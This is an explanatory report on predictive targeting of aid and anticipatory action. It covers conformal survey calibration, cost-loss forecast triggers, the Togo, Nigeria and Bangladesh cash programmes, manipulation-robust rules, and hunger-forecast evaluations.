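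Like other conformal methods, SAFE needs a recent local calibration survey, but the survey can be small. With a 5% exclusion limit, it must include at least 19 poor neighbourhoods, or about 76 neighbourhoods in total if a quarter are poor. With only 19, however, the true exclusion rate has about a one-in-seven chance of being above 10%. Surveying more neighbourhoods would reduce this risk at little cost to a national programme.

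The simulation assumes that a follow-up survey always correctly establishes whether a neighbourhood is eligible. If a survey average has a standard error of 3 points, a neighbourhood with a true score of 18 will appear to be above an eligibility line of 20 about one time in four. These mistakes would add to the exclusion errors that SAFE limits.

As with average coverage, the rate for one group can be much higher than that limit. When Pettersson and colleagues applied SAFE to a map, it mostly gave aid directly in poorer rural areas, sent surveyors to many smaller cities and withheld aid from dense city centres. Poor districts in large cities may therefore be at particular risk of missing out on aid, as in the simulated programmes for the Philippines and the United States. Calibrating separately for urban and rural areas should help, but the researchers have not tested this with SAFE.

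Finally, SAFE treats eligibility as yes or no. Leaving out a village with a score of 5 counts the same as leaving out one with a score of 19, and giving aid to a village at 21 counts as waste. Pettersson and colleagues acknowledge that helping a village just above the line may do more good than paying for another survey. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) uses a graded measure, which squares each household's remaining shortfall from the poverty line after the transfer. Under this measure, leaving someone 50 cents a day short counts 25 times as much as leaving someone 10 cents short. The study also penalizes income above the line after the transfer. A graded version of SAFE could send surveyors where a mistake would do the most harm, but someone would first have to decide how much worse deep poverty is than mild poverty.

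### What it costs not to know who is poor

Pettersson and colleagues justify their approach partly by citing evidence that identifying eligible recipients costs about as much as the poverty gap, the total needed to lift everyone to the poverty line. They cite *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), which simulated cash transfers in 23 countries. It estimated that reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the population would cost US$170 billion a year, 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the poverty gap.

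*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (September 2026 version) covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's extreme poor, people living on less than US$2.15 a day at 2017 international prices. The researchers trained a model on 60% of the households in each consumption survey to predict how poor a household might be from facts that officials can check, such as housing materials. They then used the model to set transfers for the other 40%. With transfers set this way, reducing extreme poverty to 1% in every country would cost US$211 billion a year, compared with US$52 billion if officials knew every household's consumption. Paying everyone the full US$2.15 a day would cost about five times as much as the targeted transfers.

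The difference between US$211 billion and US$52 billion is money that goes to people who are not poor, or who need less than they receive, because officials cannot tell exactly who needs how much. Surveys cost little by comparison.

In Togo, the researchers could match surveyed households to their exact locations, so they also tried setting transfers from Google's satellite embeddings alone.

| Information used in Togo | Cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1%, compared with household data |
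|---|---|
| Household data and satellite data | 6% lower |
| Household data | – |
| Satellite data | 18% higher |
| None, with the same transfer for everyone | About 55% higher |

The last figure follows from the researchers' finding that using satellite data cut the cost by 24% compared with equal transfers. The satellite results may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers tried seven sets of satellite features before choosing one.

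Collecting the household data would cost an extra US$16 million but save US$272 million in transfers. Surveying everyone therefore seems better here, whereas in the SAFE simulation it was better to survey only the undecided places. The results differ mainly because of the size of the programmes. Togo's simulated transfers come to roughly US$1.5 billion a year, so even a small improvement in targeting covers the cost of a questionnaire. If the saving stayed proportional to transfers, the questionnaire would cost more than it saved in a programme with less than about US$90 million in transfers. Many relief programmes are smaller than that, and for them satellite data followed by selective surveys could be better.

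In the 34-country simulation, simple rules also cost more. Giving every recipient in a country the same amount, as a yes-or-no programme does, would cost 39% more than varying the amount. Using only a household's region and whether it is urban or rural would cost 45% more than using the full household data. Costs also rise steeply as a programme tries to reach the last few poor households, and ending extreme poverty completely would require paying almost everyone. An agency that sets SAFE's exclusion limit close to zero faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

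More training data would probably be worth buying. Training on 10% less data raised the cost of transfers by 1%. If 10% more data lowered it by 1%, that would save about US$3 billion worldwide, while the extra interviews would cost tens of millions of dollars. The researchers could not test this because they had no larger surveys. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes that few studies have compared spending on better targeting with spending on the aid itself.

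Phone data can look even cheaper than satellite data. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, did not count the cost of collecting and analysing phone records because it becomes tiny per household in a large programme. The paper adds that asking each applicant for consent would cost something.

### When to act on a forecast

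An agency preparing for a flood faces a similar choice. It can pay for early action that may turn out to be unnecessary, or wait and risk a loss that it could have prevented. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the flood comes, and p the probability of the flood. Acting costs C whatever happens and saves L with probability p, so it is worthwhile on average when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

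If acting costs 20 and the avoidable loss L is 100, the agency should act when the probability is above 0.2. L includes only the damage that the action would prevent. If a flood would do 400 in damage and early action would prevent a quarter of it, the trigger is 20/100, not 20/400. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) makes the same distinction for crews that remove ice from power lines, since sending them out early prevents only some of the damage.

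Suppose the agency spends 200 acting on ten forecasts that each give a probability of 0.3. If the forecasts are right on average, three floods come and the agency avoids losses of 300, for a net gain of 10 per forecast. No flood follows the other seven actions, but this does not mean that the rule failed. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, point out that no agency can act ahead of events without some false alarms.

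Repeating the action does not average out losses caused by wrong probabilities. If floods forecast with a probability of 0.3 actually come only one time in ten, then over ten forecasts the agency still spends 200 but avoids losses of only 100. It loses an average of 10 per forecast, and the total loss grows as it acts on more forecasts.

Such an error can take a long time to find. If a river gets one flood forecast of 0.3 each year and the forecasts are correct, there will be three floods in ten years on average. But there is still a 15% chance of at most one flood, as one would expect if the true probability were 0.1. Ten years of records may therefore not be enough to tell a good forecast from one that makes the agency lose money.

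A wrong probability does harm only when it changes the decision. If the trigger for acting is a probability of 0.2, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows this in a simulation of several ways to combine forecasts. When the cost of acting was half the avoidable loss, all the methods did equally well. When it was a fifth of the loss, simple averaging led to an expense of 0.182, about 10% more than the minimum of 0.165.

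That study applies the rule to deciding when to send a case for review, which is similar to deciding when to send surveyors. If a survey costs 100, and finding a poor village that would otherwise get nothing prevents a loss of 400, the survey is worthwhile when the village has more than a 25% chance of being poor. An agency using this rule has to assign a number to the harm of leaving out a poor village. SAFE avoids this by setting a limit on exclusions, but it doesn't show whether a stricter limit would be worth the extra money.

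### Putting the rule into practice

Researchers compare forecasts by their relative economic value, which is 0 if following the forecast costs as much as relying on long-run averages and 1 if it costs as little as following a perfect forecast. In the power-line study, expected costs were US$69,064 with long-run averages, US$51,913 with the forecast and US$39,055 with a perfect forecast. The forecast's relative economic value was therefore (69,064 − 51,913)/(69,064 − 39,055), or 0.57.

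Forecasts that give probabilities are useful to more people than single predictions, because users with different costs can each choose how high the probability must be before they act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an ensemble of them, which gives a probability based on how many members predict an event. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast had value when a precaution cost between 6% and 56% of the loss it could avoid. The ensemble had value from 1% to 71%, so only the ensemble would benefit someone considering a very cheap precaution against a large loss. The ensemble's highest value fell from about 0.7 at one day ahead to less than 0.3 at ten days.

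In 2025, an Indian programme sent 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would start. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains that the forecasters could not recommend one best action because farmers' options and risks differ, so they designed the forecasts to let farmers weigh the risks for themselves.

Ficchì, Mir and Castelletti (2025), in *Enhancing global flood forecasts in Southern Africa using Deep Learning*, trained a network to correct river forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System up to seven days ahead. They assessed the results using the Red Cross plan for early action on floods in Mozambique, counting hits and false alarms and estimating the value of the actions. They report that the corrections greatly reduced the forecasts' large biases and gave useful warnings further ahead. Young, Bhattacharya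 and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Decision Support for Anticipatory Flood Actions in Alexandria City, Egypt*, compare several possible actions instead of one, choosing the one with the lowest expected loss. The city can update the choice between 72 and 12 hours before the flood.

Thompson and Gibbins suggest graded triggers, with cheap actions taken on early, uncertain forecasts and expensive ones on later, more certain forecasts. For example, if checking supplies costs 2 and avoids a loss of 40, the agency should do it once the probability of the event reaches 0.05. If an evacuation costs 60 and avoids a loss of 100, the agency should hold off until the probability reaches 0.6. They also suggest letting agencies cancel an action if the forecast changes. Both ideas make a plan harder to explain, so Thompson and Gibbins recommend them mainly for established schemes.

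The avoidable loss, L, is often the least certain number in the rule. If an agency would help after the flood anyway, L is only the extra harm that earlier help prevents. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?* suggests that after moderate shocks, households given modest sums early may end up about as well off as those helped later. Early help then mainly shortens their suffering. An agency that assumes a loss of 100 would act at a probability of 0.2, but if early help avoids a loss of only 25, it should wait for a probability of 0.8.

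## Aid programmes that chose recipients by prediction

In a real programme, unlike in a simulation, households that a model selects get money only if they hear about the offer, register and have a way to receive the payment. Togo and Nigeria used predictions to choose who received cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers in Bangladesh later compared prediction with two older ways of choosing recipients. Aiken and colleagues also mention satellite-targeted aid in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi in their ten-country study.

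### Togo: satellites chose the areas, phone records chose the people

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth. But it had a recent voter roll that listed occupations, so it began with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received roughly US$20 a month through their mobile phones for three months.

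Later that year, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside. They wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and had enough money for 29% of those who registered. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the two predictions the programme used.

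Deep learning helped to choose the cantons. A model trained on DHS surveys from neighbouring countries used satellite data to estimate relative wealth in squares 2.4 km wide, and the researchers averaged the estimates within each canton. These averages had a correlation of 0.57 with surveyed consumption, though the survey covered few households per canton.

A simpler model, a set of boosted decision trees, chose the individual recipients. It used between 857 and 1,042 features of each subscriber's phone records, such as the number of contacts, calls at night and mobile-money balances. Its training data included 8,915 usable phone interviews with subscribers from September 2020. A phone call is too short to measure consumption, so the ground truth was a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from questions about possessions and household members. This test accounts for 48% of the variation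 in consumption nationally, but the version designed for rural areas accounts for only 17% there, so the ground truth for the rural programme was a rough prediction of consumption.

The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed. For the hypothetical national programme, the researchers had a survey that measured consumption.

| How to choose recipients | Exclusion error, rural Novissi | Exclusion error, national programme |
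|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test (not possible in 2020) | – | 37% |

Extending the Lomé rule to the countryside would have been worse than choosing recipients at random. The phone model did better there than any other method available to the government, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. Nationally, paying farm workers would have done slightly better than using the phone model.

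In the rural programme, the exclusion error was 13% lower with the phone model than when choosing prefectures, and 21% lower than when choosing cantons. Tan and colleagues give the range for this programme as 4–21%, but the 4% comes from the national simulation.

The researchers calculated these figures by applying each rule to phone subscribers they had surveyed, not by auditing the people who received money. Only 35% of the phone numbers they drew led to a completed interview. They reweighted the answers to allow for this, but people who could not be reached by phone may differ in ways that phone records do not show.

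### People whom the model never scored

The model scored only people who had managed to register. About 40% of voters in the chosen cantons tried, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If poor voters tried and succeeded at the same rates, then of every 100, 40 would try and 29 would succeed. The model, which identifies 47% of the poorest, would select 14 of those 29 and wrongly reject 15. The other 71 would never get a score. This calculation is rough because the rates come from different groups of people, but it suggests that better publicity and easier registration could have helped more poor people than a better model.

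Registering was not always enough, because the model also needed a history of phone use. About 27% of registrations did not match one, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used the ones they had.

The programme was likely to miss some of the people who needed it most, because people registered by phone. In a 2018–2019 survey, 71% of men in rural Togo owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Several people could register through one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter ID. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed US$1.75 per person a day, compared with US$2.56 for those that gave one.

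Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the phone model wrongly excluded women more often than men. However, they tested this on households with matching phone records, so the result does not cover women who had no phone. Accuracy also differed between regions of Togo (*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, 2022).

### How quickly the phone model went out of date

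Novissi's model used a survey carried out just before the rural expansion. To see how it would perform without recent data, the researchers tested versions in which the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. Predictive accuracy fell by 4–6%, and the share of selected people who were actually among the poorest fell by 10–14%. These losses were nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

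This decay can happen because people become richer or poorer, which makes old phone records misleading, or because the habits that distinguish rich from poor change. For example, heavy use of mobile data might be a good sign of wealth until cheap smartphones arrive. New phone records solve only the first problem, and the second requires new interviews.

### Nigeria: a map for places without a survey

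In early 2020, Nigeria's government had poverty figures for the country's 37 states but not for its 8,808 wards. The 2018 Demographic and Health Survey had interviewed households in only 13.8% of wards. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, tested whether a satellite-based poverty map could fill the gaps. Partly because of their analysis, the government used the map for a cash programme for the urban poor. The programme began making payments in January 2021 and eventually reached one million recipients.

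This system also used deep learning for only one part of the work. A deep network extracted features from satellite images, and boosted decision trees combined these with data such as mobile coverage to predict wealth. The map ranked places but did not distinguish between households in the same ward.

Smythe and Blumenstock took their ground truth from a 2018–2019 survey of 22,110 households that was not used to make the map. They simulated a programme that chose the poorest wards and paid 7.3 million people, a tenth of Nigeria's poor.

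| Source used to choose wards | Poor people paid | Other people paid | Poor people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite map | 6.75 million | 0.60 million | 66.7 million |
| DHS, with estimates for unsurveyed wards | 5.79 million | 1.56 million | 67.7 million |

The map cut inclusion errors by 62% but exclusion errors by only 1.4%. Both figures describe the same improvement, in which nearly a million places went to poor people instead of people who were not poor. The second figure is small because a programme that can fund only a tenth of the poor must exclude the rest, however well it chooses recipients.

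The map's advantage came from its coverage. In wards where the DHS had interviewed people, choosing by the survey or the map worked equally well, with about 92% of payments reaching the poor. For choosing whole states, the survey was clearly better, at 80% compared with 68% for the map. A government with a recent survey of every ward would have had little reason to use the map.

This evidence comes from comparing the map with conditions in 2018–2019, before the pandemic and the programme, and does not show who received money in 2021. The evaluation survey did not cover 77% of wards, and the map was less accurate in very remote regions. The national results may overstate the map's accuracy for a programme limited to towns, since satellite maps are usually worse at distinguishing between urban areas than at distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

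Any programme that chooses recipients by area can miss poor people who live in richer areas. Smythe and Blumenstock also simulated choosing wards using ground-truth data rather than predictions. Igbo speakers and households headed by women still received a smaller share of the aid than their share of the poor, while Hausa speakers received a larger one.

### Bangladesh: phone records against a questionnaire and the neighbours

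In 2023, GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh paid 30,000 taka (about US$300) to each of 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a southern district. They aimed to reach the poorest 21%. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used the programme to compare a phone model, a proxy means test and community meetings. At each meeting, 12 to 25 residents ranked the households in their neighbourhood.

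The phone model again used boosted decision trees, this time with 1,578 features, rather than a deep network. The ground truth was better than in rural Togo, because interviewers measured the consumption of 5,006 households directly. The phone model and the questionnaire were trained on three-quarters of these households and tested on the rest.

| Method | Exclusion error | Cost per household screened |
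|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | US$1.25 |
| Phone records | 68% | About zero |
| Community meeting | 74% | US$2.33 |
| Poorest areas | 76% | – |
| Lottery | 79% | – |

The questionnaire was far more accurate than the phone model, and combining both kinds of data was no more accurate than using the questionnaire alone. The gap was smaller in Togo, where the national simulation covered a more varied population and left out households without matching phone records. Tan and colleagues report that in Afghanistan, phone records (AUC 0.68) did nearly as well as a list of assets (AUC 0.73) at finding the very poorest households.

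Some of the community meetings' errors may reflect disagreement about who is in need. The organisers asked for the households with the lowest socio-economic status, not the lowest consumption. The meetings were also more likely than the other two methods to choose widows and widowers.

Lack of a phone mattered less than in Togo, because only 4% of households had none and these were no poorer on average than the rest. The researchers measured consumption only once, so they could not test how quickly each method goes out of date.

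### When a less accurate method helps more

Money spent on screening cannot go to recipients, so the most accurate method is not always the best. Aiken and colleagues compared the methods by the welfare they would produce, counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. On this scale, a method with perfect, free information about every household would score 100%.

In Bangladesh, the programme had US$5 million and screened about 100,000 households. Each recipient would get US$229 with the questionnaire and US$236 with the phone model. The extra US$7 was too little to make up for the phone model's additional errors, and the questionnaire did better (58.5% against 45.1%). In Togo, the same budget had to cover 207,000 households. Each recipient would get US$78 with the questionnaire and US$82 with the phone model, and the phone model did slightly better (68.1% against 65.7%).

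The result for Togo probably understates the phone model's lead. The paper gives the cost of a questionnaire there as US$4.00 per household, but its screening total of US$311,650 matches a cost of US$1.25 per household. At US$4.00, only about US$69 would be left for each recipient.

The researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with little money for each household they must screen. The price of a survey also mattered most in the simulations of selective surveys.

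### What a rejected applicant could learn

A limited search found no record of what Novissi told people it turned down. It also found no count of appeals, successful or not, for any of the three programmes, so it is unclear whether appeals corrected any errors. The way the systems worked does show which reasons the programmes could easily have given for rejecting someone.

The choice of areas is easy to explain. An official can publish the list of 100 cantons and tell someone that theirs is not on it, even if nobody can explain why that canton got its rating on the satellite map.

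A personal score is much harder to explain. Nobody can follow a thousand features through a large set of decision trees, and an attribution would have the weaknesses described earlier. The Togo model relied heavily on location features, such as the share of calls made in each prefecture. A version that used only those features had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full model. For many applicants, an accurate explanation might be that people who make calls from the same places tend to be better off, which is not evidence about the applicant's own circumstances.

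If the government had used a rule that everyone understands and paid those who spend least on calls and texts, it would have missed 68% of the poorest, almost as many as a lottery would have.

An appeal can correct an error only if it brings in new information, because the same model gives the same records the same score. Some mistakes would be simple to fix, such as when an applicant explains that the SIM card was new or that a richer relative had been using it. If the records are right but the prediction is wrong, someone has to find out how the applicant lives. A 15-minute questionnaire cost US$1.25 in Bangladesh, though about US$4.00 is typical elsewhere. The questionnaire would not settle every appeal fairly, since it missed 48% of the poorest households in Bangladesh.

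Some laws require reasons for automated decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also called for explanations, but it was not binding. Neither the regulation nor the blueprint governs how Togo, Nigeria or Bangladesh gives aid to its residents.

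### The worry about gaming

The better people understand a rule, the more easily they can change what it measures. This also happens without machine learning. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

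The same researchers ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to study how people game predictions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the latest results. An app recorded how participants used their phones and set them a new challenge each week. Some weeks it paid them for a single behaviour, such as sending texts, which let the researchers measure how easily people could change it. Later, it offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about US$10) if it guessed that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula the app used to guess and a calculator for their earnings.

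Suppose a rule pays β cents for each text, and someone who would normally send x₀ texts a week sends x instead. The researchers assume that the effort costs ½c(x − x₀)², so each further text is more trouble than the last. The person gains most by stopping when the trouble of one more text equals the payment:

$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The estimated value of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. Paying one cent for each would therefore lead to about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls.

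People differ in how easily they can change their habits. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Subtracting 29 texts from each person's count would therefore work only if everyone sent 29 extra. Once a rule rewards texting, the number of texts partly measures how good people are at gaming the rule.

### Rules that stay accurate when people know them

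An ordinary rule fits the behaviour that people showed before anyone paid them for it. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the rule that would be most accurate after people had responded to it. With a single behaviour, this means finding the α and β that minimise

$$E\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where y is the payment the programme would ideally make. Such a rule generally gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake. For predicting income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust one deducted 0.107 cents and relied mostly on calls.

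The table shows the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over all the characteristics.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | US$3.78 | US$4.64 |
| Robust to gaming | US$3.71 | US$4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The paper reports a 9.3% increase for the robust rule, but this compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden ordinary rule. Compared with the hidden robust rule, the increase is 11%. By either measure, the robust rule's increase was less than half the ordinary rule's. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to rule out chance.

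Hiding the formula protected the ordinary rule during the experiment. When people could not see the formula, 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75% when they could. But secrecy may not last. The researchers describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's rule over several months, then took US$30,000 in one day.

Retraining an ordinary rule after people have adapted to it may not help either. In a simulation designed to show severe gaming, each new rule fit the latest data well but became inaccurate as soon as people responded to it. The average squared error stayed above 1,000 in every retrained version reported, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

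The Kenyan results may not carry over to aid. The phone data accounted for only about 3% of the variation in income, and the rules used at most three behaviours. Participants in the income challenge were also trying to look rich, whereas an aid applicant wants to look poor. People in the experiment responded less to penalties than to rewards, so they may be less willing to give up calls than to make extra ones. But an applicant could keep one SIM card for the programme, barely use it, and make calls with another.

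Timing also gives some protection against manipulation. Rural Novissi scored people on their phone use from March to September 2020 and opened registration in November. By the time people could have learned the formula, they could no longer change the records it used. A government making a one-off payment could therefore fully explain how it chose recipients once it has collected the data. If it makes repeated payments, people could use the explanation to change their behaviour before the next round.

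A published rule also has to be understandable. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app rounded the weights and used phrases such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make". A rule becomes harder to explain as it relies more on behaviour that is difficult to fake. The number of texts someone sends is easy to explain and very easy to change, while the day-to-day variation in texts is harder to change but means little to most people.

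An aid agency could not easily run months of paid challenges before each programme. A cheaper option, tested in the appendix, is to ask people how much they would change each behaviour for a given payment. When predicting income, a robust rule based on these answers had an expected error of US$3.64 when disclosed, compared with US$3.88 for an ordinary rule and US$3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey-based rule did not improve predictions of intelligence. The researchers calculated these errors from their model of behaviour and did not try the survey-based rules on participants.

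## Reports from hunger-warning and disaster-response teams

While cash programmes like Togo's use predictions to choose recipients, teams that respond to famines and disasters use them to decide where to send food, money or inspectors, often before anyone can measure the need. Researchers have tested hunger forecasts fairly thoroughly, but many accounts of how teams use predictions come from the teams themselves or from organisations that build the tools.

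### How analysts build a hunger forecast

Most hunger forecasts predict a phase on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from 1 (minimal) through 2 (stressed), 3 (crisis) and 4 (emergency) to 5 (famine). An area gets the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. If 10% are in phase 4 and another 15% are in phase 3, 25% are in phase 3 or worse, so the area is in phase 3.

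Analysts at FEWS NET, the US-funded famine-warning network, produce a full forecast every four months. According to its *How We Make Projections*, they describe current hunger, state their assumptions about the coming months, and work out how these would affect poor households' income and food. They then classify the households and the area, and list events that could change the forecast.

In a hypothetical herding district, a goat sells for US$60 and grain costs US$0.50 a kilogram, so a family that sells one goat can buy 120 kg. Analysts assume that poor rains will leave the animals thin and cut the price of a goat to US$45, while a bad harvest raises the price of grain to US$0.75. The family could then buy only 60 kg. The analysts use this figure, along with what they know about herds and savings, to judge how many families will go short of food.

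Climate scientists review the analysts' draft weather assumptions every month, according to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*. A reader who disagrees with an assumption, or learns that the rains have come after all, can see which part of the forecast to change. An attribution for a deep network does not show this. The last step of the analysts' forecast is harder to inspect, because they weigh evidence that may conflict and no formula records how much weight they gave each piece.

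### How statistical models do it

A statistical model learns which conditions preceded which phases in past cases. The best-known public system is HungerMap Live, run by the UN's World Food Programme (WFP). Its first version, from January 2020, mainly estimated current hunger in countries that lacked recent data. In April 2026, WFP released a version that adds forecasts for 16 countries WFP calls hunger hotspots. The forecasts use predictive models provided with Google's support. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for these models.

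In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) built a model that forecasts food crises from newspaper articles. They collected 11.2 million articles about food-insecure countries and used language software to find phrases that writers linked to famine, such as "floods" and "pests". They kept 167 phrases whose frequency helped to predict later phases of food insecurity. For each district and month, they calculated the share of articles that mentioned both the district and a given phrase, which gave the model inputs with readable names. A random forest then turned these shares into a forecast.

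### Comparisons with a simple rule

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared FEWS NET's short-term projections since 2016 with its next assessments in 24 African countries and Yemen. The projections matched the assessed phase in 78% of cases, only slightly more often than a rule that repeated the previous phase (76%). Nearly all of the incorrect projections were off by a single phase.

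The analysts add more than the gap of two percentage points suggests, because a no-change rule is right whenever the phase stays the same but can never predict a new crisis. Accuracy also varied by country, from about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions are more stable or better understood, to 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia.

In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of statistical models, using data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. They trained each model on past data, tested it on the next four months, then moved forward in time and repeated the process. The models predicted whether an area would be in phase 3 or worse after three, six or nine months. They made separate predictions for the phases assigned by FEWS NET and for those assigned by the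 IPC's committees and their West African counterpart.

The models beat the no-change rule, but one of the measures, the Brier score, favours them because they forecast probabilities while the rule forecasts with certainty. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. A no-change rule that is right 80% of the time scores 0.20. If its forecasts were the same but made with 80% confidence, it would score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 without using any new information about hunger. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. Their models also did better on plain yes-or-no forecasts, though by less for FEWS NET's phases than for the IPC's, so at least part of the improvement is real.

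Scores for single countries also need to be compared with what guessing would achieve. For Afghanistan, the model scored 0.963 with IPC phases and 0.404 with FEWS NET phases. The score is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. A model that guesses would score the same as the share of cases that are crises, which was 0.907 in the IPC data and 0.293 in the FEWS NET data. The model therefore beat guessing by less with IPC phases (about 0.06) than with FEWS NET phases (about 0.11), despite its much higher IPC score.

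Machefer and colleagues had little success forecasting emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and worsening crises, which may be the forecasts aid agencies need most. When they withheld the previous phase from the models, only forecasts of phase 3 or worse were satisfactory. The models had too few examples of emergencies and worsening crises to learn from. In half of the test periods, fewer than 5% of cases were positive.

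### Comparisons with analysts

Two studies compared models with FEWS NET's own forecasts and got different results. Balashankar and colleagues looked for outbreaks, which they defined as a rise to phase 3 or worse that lasted at least two reporting periods. Their test data covered 21 countries from 2009 to 2020 and included 1,852 outbreaks.

| Forecast | Outbreaks found | Alarms that were correct |
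|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET analysts | 51% | 71% |
| Model with conflict, price and weather data | 62% | 80% |
| Model with news | 77% | 80% |
| Model with both | 91% | 80% |

The combined model also found 43 of the 48 outbreaks that reached phase 4 or 5. It predicted that a crisis would begin, which is easier than predicting how severe it would become.

*Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker results in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia between 2019 and 2022. With forecasts up to three months ahead, the boosted decision trees predicted about 20% of the 96 new crises in herding areas and 20–50% of the 22 in areas that mix herding and farming. FEWS NET predicted similar shares in these areas but raised more false alarms. In crop-farming areas, the model predicted none of the 35 new crises, while FEWS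 NET predicted between 25% and 65%, depending on how far ahead it forecast.

Different definitions explain some of the contrast. Busker and colleagues counted a forecast as wrong if it put the start of a crisis one period too early, even though such a warning would still be useful. Their test period also included the war that broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. Their model greatly underestimated hunger there, even though its inputs included conflict data. Balashankar and colleagues' data end in July 2020, before the war began.

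The evidence suggests that a model can match analysts in some places and fail in others nearby, so a warning team would need results for its own type of area. The evidence does not show whether models or analysts are better in general.

Another weakness of all these tests is that they treat later phase classifications, which are expert judgements, as the truth. A model that scores well has learned to predict what analysts will conclude, including any mistakes they usually make. FEWS NET's latest assessment was also often the most important input for Busker and colleagues' model. Machefer and colleagues' best models lost at most 7 percentage points without the previous phase, but they still needed years of past phases for training.

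Forecasts of child malnutrition avoid this problem because health workers can weigh and measure children, but they have not been very accurate. *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier models predicted poorly and explores whether frequent new measurements would help. *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya* reports moderate performance and concludes that it is unclear whether its models predict better than experts do.

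### Why an important feature may not be a cause

Machefer and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation can show an aid agency what to do about a crisis. For each input, they compared the average SHAP value, which measures how much the forecasts depend on that input, with an estimate of how much a sudden worsening in it raises the probability of a crisis three months later. They made the estimate by comparing each area with itself at other times and adjusting for other conditions.

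| Input | Importance in the forecasts | Effect of a shock on the probability of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Food price level | Highest of all | None detected |
| INFORM index of a country's disaster risk | Second highest | Impossible to estimate |
| Annual rainfall | High | +1.9 percentage points for a severe shortfall |
| Conflict events (ACLED database) | Among the lowest | +1.7 percentage points |
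| Conflict events (UCDP database) | Among the lowest | +4.9 percentage points |

The INFORM index barely changes from year to year, so it helps the model distinguish Yemen from Ghana but cannot explain why a crisis starts in a particular month. Battles make hunger more likely where they happen, but they are a poor general predictor of hunger because most hungry areas have not had one recently. An agency that read the SHAP ranking as a list of causes would give too little attention to conflict.

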